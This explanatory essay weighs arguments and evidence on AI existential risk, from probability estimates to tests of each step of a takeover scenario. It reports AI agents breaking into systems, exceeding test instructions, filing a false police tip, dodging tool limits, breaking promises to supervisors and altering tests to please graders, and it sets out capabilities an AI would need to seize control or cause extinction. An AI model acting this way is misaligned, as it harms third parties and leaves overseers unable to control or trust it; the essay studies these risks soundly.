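In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) thinks Carlsmith's 5% estimate is much too low and partly blames the method. Someone who wants to sound reasonably uncertain may give each premise a probability of around 50%, so an argument with n premises will produce a result of about 1 in 2<sup>n</sup>, whatever it is about. Three premises give 12.5% and six give 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these, and Soares worries that it mainly reflects how Carlsmith divided up the argument.

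Carlsmith had already warned about this, and also that people might not raise their later probabilities enough after assuming that the earlier premises are true. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies and governments have an even chance of being competent. Each of two safeguards has a 10% chance of failing if they are competent and a 90% chance if they aren't. The chance that both safeguards fail is then 41%, not the 25% found by multiplying their overall 50% chances of failing. If one fails, companies and governments are probably incompetent, so the chance that the other fails rises to 82%.

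A third problem is that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, even without strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith therefore treats 5% as a lower bound and would add perhaps one or two percentage points.

Soares shows that multiplication can also support pessimism. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take the danger seriously and handle it competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions would give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that people might survive without all three. He also argues that multiplying is right when a claim really does need many things to happen, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is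 eating them.

The number of premises explains only a small part of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. Soares's estimates give a 77% chance of catastrophe with a three-premise version of the argument and 69% with all six premises. The two mostly disagree about how likely the premises are. Soares puts 90% on the third premise and 95% on the fifth, while Carlsmith puts 40% on each. Replacing those two numbers in Carlsmith's calculation with Soares's raises the result from 5% to 27%.

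Part of this disagreement is about how people would react to a serious accident. Soares expects them to carry on as before, noting that COVID-19 did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds this example fairly compelling, but points to the strong reactions to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He thinks an AI that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it would provoke research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares agrees that it might, but doubts that an AI could kill so many people without being able to kill everyone.

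### What disagreement about form does to the total

People can also reach different totals because they expect different machines. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if AGI is a single agent and 5% if it is many systems. If s is the probability of a single agent, the total is:

Risk = s × 20% + (1 − s) × 5%

Someone who is 80% sure that AGI will be a single agent gets a 17% chance of catastrophe, about twice the 8% that someone who is only 20% sure gets, even though they agree on how dangerous each form would be. To narrow that gap, they would need evidence about which form AGI will take, rather than more argument about whether a single agent would seek power.

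People can also reach the same total from different estimates. A third person sees a 20% chance that AGI will be a single agent, and puts the risk at 45% in that case and 10% if it is many systems, which also gives a total of 17%. If it became clear that AGI would be many systems, the first person's estimate would fall to 5%, but the third person's would fall only to 10%. Two people with the same overall estimate may therefore want quite different policies.

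Someone with no idea which form is more likely could say only that the risk is between 5% and 20%. Choosing the midpoint, 12.5%, would mean assuming that both forms are equally likely, which is itself a claim about AI.

### What experts have estimated

People who work on AI often express their fears as a "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines this as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and notes that there is no scientific way to determine it. The estimates are also hard to compare because people have different outcomes in mind.

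In September 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interprets this as including serious misuse of AI as well as existential risks. Someone could therefore agree with Amodei's figure and still think extinction very unlikely.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He considered the risk from present models low. His concern was "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", so his estimate depends on how likely that is to happen within ten years. Someone who expects slower progress could agree with him about how dangerous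 superintelligence would be and still give a much lower number.

Surveys cover more people but don't always define AGI. A 2022 survey of language researchers left the term undefined, so respondents who gave the same answer may have been imagining different machines. A survey of people attending an event in February 2026 defined AGI as an AI system "(or collection of systems)" that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. The definition specifies how broad AGI's abilities must be but deliberately allows for either one system or many, so the 25% figure combines answers from people who may have expected different forms of AGI. The attendees were not a random sample of experts.

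Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would do within five years. The descriptions of the risks they rated most severe refer to "AI systems" and don't mention AGI.

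If organisations and governments continued as they were, the experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% from weapons and cyberattacks. They put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more. With practical safety measures in place, only five remained above 10%, though all 24 were above 5%.

These figures are higher than Carlsmith's 5% by 2070, but the threshold for catastrophe was far lower. An event counted if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to civilisation on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion by Carlsmith's figures, so an equally expensive AI accident would have counted even if nobody died.

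The 24 risks also overlap. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The estimates add up to more than 120% even with the safety measures, so they can't be combined into one p(doom).

Other surveys measure support for policies. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a November survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Their estimates of the risk can't be inferred from these answers, because someone might think even a 2% risk of extinction justifies a halt.

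### Beyond a single probability

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that a probability is often the wrong thing to ask for. Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. He separates randomness, such as how a die will land, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on its faces. He thinks ignorance is by far the larger problem for existential risks from AI.

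In Lohn's example, someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is one in three, because one of the three sides seen has a star. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so Lohn puts "Belief" at 1/6. As many as four sides could have stars, so "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between the two comes from the three unseen sides.

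The same method works for an expert's opinion. Let C be the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, N the strength of the evidence against it, and I the expert's ignorance, with all three adding up to 1. Then:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

Lohn applies this to a study in which a "concerned" group rated an AI catastrophe 250 times as likely as a group of "skeptics" did. He shows that the two groups could, mathematically, have seen equally strong evidence for a catastrophe.

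| | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

In this version, the groups disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they don't know. A policymaker who heard only "25%" might think the concerned group had strong evidence. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups really believed this. In interviews and written comments, the concerned group cited cases in which more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, while the sceptics argued that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The two groups probably also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe.

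The table also shows a weakness in turning these figures into probabilities. The concerned group's 25% comes from a tiny amount of evidence, split one to three, so another 0.1 percentage points of evidence for a catastrophe would raise it to 50%. For someone with no evidence either way, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer.

Combining experts' opinions is harder still. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and they have independent evidence. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, the combined Belief is 32%, higher than either alone, because nothing counts against a catastrophe. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the combined Belief falls to about 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling conflict between the experts. The experts' figures for catastrophe are the same in both cases, so anyone combining them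 also has to know how much of the remainder is ignorance.

Many AI experts have read the same papers, so their opinions are not independent. For such experts, Lohn recommends a different method that finds a compromise between their views instead of treating each as new evidence. He acknowledges that no method is best for every case and that some give paradoxical results.

Lohn's practical proposal is simpler: policymakers should keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but also ask how strong the evidence for it is and how strong the evidence against it is. He warns that the answers would still be attempts to "quantify the unknowable". They might even be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have had more practice estimating.

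## Which steps of the scenarios have been tested?

Lohn wants policymakers to ask how strong the evidence is, and it varies widely between the steps of the takeover scenario. An AI would need the ability to carry out a plan, a motive to act against people, a way past its overseers, and physical means. Researchers have measured the abilities many times and have recently begun to test motives. They have studied the last step, killing everyone, only in theory.

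### Long tasks

A takeover would be a long project, and METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a project an AI can handle. METR records how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve in which a model's chance of success is:

1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its horizon. If β were 1, a model with a 24-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of six-hour tasks and 25% of 72-hour ones. These hours measure how long a person would take, and the model may finish much sooner.

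The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. If that continued, models would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, in a little under two years. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the full period covered by its data.

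The horizons are quite uncertain. METR's earlier set had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or longer. In March, METR (2026) warned that its estimates could often be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The human times are uncertain too, because some people fail at a task and nobody finishes some of the hardest ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles every horizon doesn't change how fast they grow. The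 trend could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

The same proportional increase in task length also takes more improvement at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AIs to estimate how a task's difficulty rises with the time it takes humans, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

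The larger doubt is whether benchmark results carry over to work that doesn't resemble a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used published data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation may account for some of this gap, but real work is also messier than tasks that can be checked automatically.

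METR has started testing models on messier tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, of the "normal technology" camp, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. But Kinniment and colleagues say models are improving at hard-to-score tasks too.

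A takeover would depend heavily on judgement, because an AI could not practise it in the real world or check its plan against known correct answers. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a conspiracy. A plan with ten stages, each with a 50% chance of success and no second attempts, would have about a one in a thousand chance of working.

### Doing science

In Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's stories, the AI also makes discoveries that people have not. Real AI can now do this in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Retraction Watch, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), reports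 that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error.

In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question about the possible shapes of space. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

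METR found that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In biology, however, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which help from the AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks.

This trial is relevant to one step in Yudkowsky's 2008 story, in which the AI finds someone to do its laboratory work. The people with AI did not do clearly better than those without it, which suggests that an inexperienced helper needs more than good instructions. But the models in the trial were more than a year older than those that produced the mathematical results, and a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit. It also tested novices, whereas an AI with money might hire an expert.

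Mathematics may be the easiest science for AI. Developers can train a model on millions of problems when a computer can check the answers, and a finished proof needs no equipment. A laboratory experiment takes manual skill and days of waiting, and it can fail for reasons nobody wrote down. The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence that AI can discover new things by reasoning, but much weaker evidence that it could develop the technology Bostrom's last phase requires.

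### Persuading people

Bostrom's AI may have to talk its way out of confinement, and Sable relies on people it has hired or deceived. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 18,978 conversations and an audience of 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was human, and a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

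| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. No individual persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

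The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Groups that made more claims persuaded people more, and accurate claims persuaded no better than inaccurate ones. An overseer could remove much of an AI's advantage by limiting how much it can write, although the slowed AI still did as well as a coached champion.

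In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, most of the effect on opinions had worn off. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

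These AIs argued openly for a position, while a plotting AI would have to hide what it was doing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence on 3,160 people. A chatbot argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without telling them that it was trying to change their minds. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

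Both results concern ordinary political opinions and small sums. An engineer who lets an AI out of confinement could lose their job, while someone who changes their mind about a tax takes no such risk. But an AI would not have to persuade the average person, because it could try many people and need only one to agree.

### Breaking into computers

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian portal for Medicare data. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach shows that an agent can get into a real system without permission, but it is little evidence of how well an agent would do against a well-defended military network or against people who expected an attack.

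Evidence of much greater skill came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) does not identify the algorithms or describe the methods. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

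Experts had relied on this cryptography without finding the same weaknesses, so the result is better evidence of superhuman ability than a single break-in. But the models found the weaknesses during tests, and the companies told the US government before telling the public. An AI in Bostrom's covert phase would have hidden the discovery. Neither model clearly had Bostrom's hacking superpower, since a rival company's model could do the same.

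### Breaking rules to finish a job

An AI that can break into computers is dangerous only if it, or someone using it, has a reason to do so. Several incidents in 2026 give some evidence about an AI's own reasons. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but they had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

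A model that believes a target is simulated has less reason to hold back, so these cases reveal little about its motives. A test by the UK AI Security Institute is harder to dismiss. The institute ran Claude Mythos 5 without its usual security safeguards, deliberately gave it internet access, and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

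The two figures, four cases in 481 million transcripts and nine in 43 runs, come from different conditions, so they are not competing estimates of how often Claude misbehaves. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave it no opportunity to attack anything. In the UK test, it had the skill, the access and a task that called for hacking. Bengio and colleagues list capability, propensity and access as the three requirements for a severe loss of control, and all three were present on a small scale in that test.

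More ordinary work produced milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four types:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

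Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent false information to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world effect and considers them much less severe than the security incidents.

An AI with a lasting aim of its own would pursue it across unrelated tasks, sometimes at the expense of the task it was given. The incidents look more like narrower faults. When Claude broke a restriction, it was mostly because the restriction kept it from finishing the job. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly attributes the hacking cases, besides poor security on the human side, to "motivated reasoning", in which a model argues itself into a convenient conclusion, and to a willingness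 to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task".

Anthropic assessed its own models, though the UK institute published an independent report alongside the October assessment. The incidents also can't rule out hidden aims, because an AI preparing a treacherous turn would avoid causing such incidents.

Narrow faults could still matter for the takeover scenario. Instrumental convergence requires only a goal that some forbidden action would serve, not a secret plan. A model that ignores a limit during an hour's work does little damage, but an AI told to make a company profitable over ten years would run into many more limits and have more to gain from ignoring them.

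### Working for the grader

Training could also give a model an aim that lasts from one task to the next. Developers often use an automated grader to score a model's answers during training, and the model may learn to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers intended. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, watching the model doesn't reveal which it has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

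The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a single training run, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and was given a coding task that tempted it to break the promise.

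| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 24% | 40% |
| Late | 9% | 87% |

The late version was more honest than the early one in the first condition and far less honest in the second. Its honesty had come to depend heavily on its predictions of what would score well. The pattern was similar in a test where a model could falsify a report.

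Højmark and colleagues used documents rather than an instruction about the grader because a capable model may recognise such an instruction as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The researchers also tested the method on choices where neither answer is right, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks and four stages of training, o3 increasingly chose the answer the grader preferred over the one favoured by users, OpenAI's leaders or EU law. When the conflict was between parties other than the grader, o3's choices changed little. The researchers then trained models to please a particular party, and the method usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

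Training a model to cheat made the tendency much stronger. Redwood Research, a safety research group, had taught an open model from OpenAI to pass coding tests by altering them. On one choice of coding style, the grader's influence on that model was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the model had probably learned something broader than how to alter them.

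This is better evidence of a lasting aim than the incidents are, because the same tendency affected both quotation marks and lying to a supervisor. But it comes from one training run, and mostly from short coding tasks. It doesn't show that the version of o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training, would behave the same way.

Seeking a high score is also different from seeking power. A model whose final goal is approval would be most dangerous where graders are absent or easy to fool, or if it tried to seize control of the grading. But a model might instead seek approval to avoid changes to its goals until nobody could correct it, which would be Bostrom's treacherous turn. The two models would behave alike in this experiment, so it can't show which kind training produces.

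The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so such motives may also become harder to notice.

### Killing everyone

Nobody can test human extinction by experiment. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, instead analyses whether an AI could kill everyone. It does not examine whether an AI would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team's leader, Michael Vermeer, writes that their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread.

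Researchers examined nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change. Nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. The explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would be catastrophic, but some people would survive and might rebuild.

The team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Communities would also isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so an AI would have to reach them in some other way, a problem Chin's pathway doesn't address.

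Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. If an AI had them made in huge quantities and international monitors did not stop it, the Earth could become uninhabitable.

So the hypothesis did not fully survive, since two of the three technologies offered a conceivable route. None of the routes could happen by accident. The team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities, and would fail without any one of them:

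- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing.
- It would have to keep going without people once society began to collapse.

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are relevant to the third of these, but no one has tested whether an AI can keep people cooperating for years in a project that will kill them. The fourth requires machines that can run and repair power stations, factories and computers without people. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

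He nevertheless opposes halting AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger. He recommends reducing nuclear stockpiles, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. These measures would also help against human attackers, and they don't depend on what form AGI takes.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies threats to human survival, replied that an AI could take control of the world first and cause human extinction later. Once in control, it could order some people to kill others, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. Past genocides show how vulnerable a population is to whoever controls it. The AI would also not need to act quickly, since it might have billions of years.

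This is a good answer to the argument from isolated survivors, because an AI with secure control could take as long as it needed to search every island. But it assumes that the AI already has lasting control over people, and doesn't explain how the AI would get it. Past genocides don't show how either, because their perpetrators were people backed by armies and governments.

Another reply is that a superintelligence may not be limited to known technologies and might invent a weapon that nobody at RAND could have considered. That is possible, but it doesn't show that an AI would find a weapon that avoids the problems RAND identified. The study is a useful guide to what an AI could do with present technology, but it doesn't settle what a much more capable machine might do.

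### From separate links to the whole chain

Even if every step passed its own test, the full sequence would still be untested. The mathematical results came from an unreleased OpenAI model, the persuasion results from several public models, and the broken promises from a version of o3 without safety training. A takeover by a single AI, or by a group of AIs working together, would require that AI or group to have all these abilities and tendencies at once.

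The researchers also supplied much of what an AI would have to arrange for itself in a real attempt. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited the audience, and the UK institute connected Mythos 5 to the internet. Without that help, the AI would have to find its own targets and resources while people who had noticed something wrong tried to stop it. Success at one step might also create problems at the next. For example, stealing money to pay for computers could lead investigators to those computers.

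Treating the links as unrelated would also be a mistake. A model that is good at long tasks is probably also better at finding software flaws, so one improvement could strengthen several links. Of the evidence here, the nine UK test runs come closest to testing links together, because the model both showed technical skill and exceeded its instructions. But the runs combined only two links, and the model was trying to complete a challenge, not to gain control of anything.

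Most of these tests measure a particular ability or tendency in existing systems, so researchers don't have to agree on what AGI is to run them.

| Step | Best evidence so far | Does it depend on a definition of AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out long tasks | Horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers (Kinniment and colleagues), but weaker results on judgement | No |
| Make discoveries | Major mathematical proofs, but no significant benefit to novices in a laboratory from mid-2025 models | No |
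| Persuade people | AI outdid experts in text conversations, but most of the effect faded (Hackenburg and colleagues) | No |
| Break into computers | The Medicare breach and newly found weaknesses in cryptography | No |
| Act against people's wishes | Rule-breaking to finish tasks (Anthropic) and reward-seeking in one training run (Højmark and colleagues) | No, but a lasting aim requires an agent |
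| Avoid oversight | The UK institute's finding that frontier models are harder to oversee | No |
| Gain lasting control of the world | No direct test | Yes, because the answer depends on how capable and broad the system is, and whether it is one agent |
| Cause extinction | RAND's study on paper | Not for known technologies, but the argument from unknown ones assumes superintelligence |
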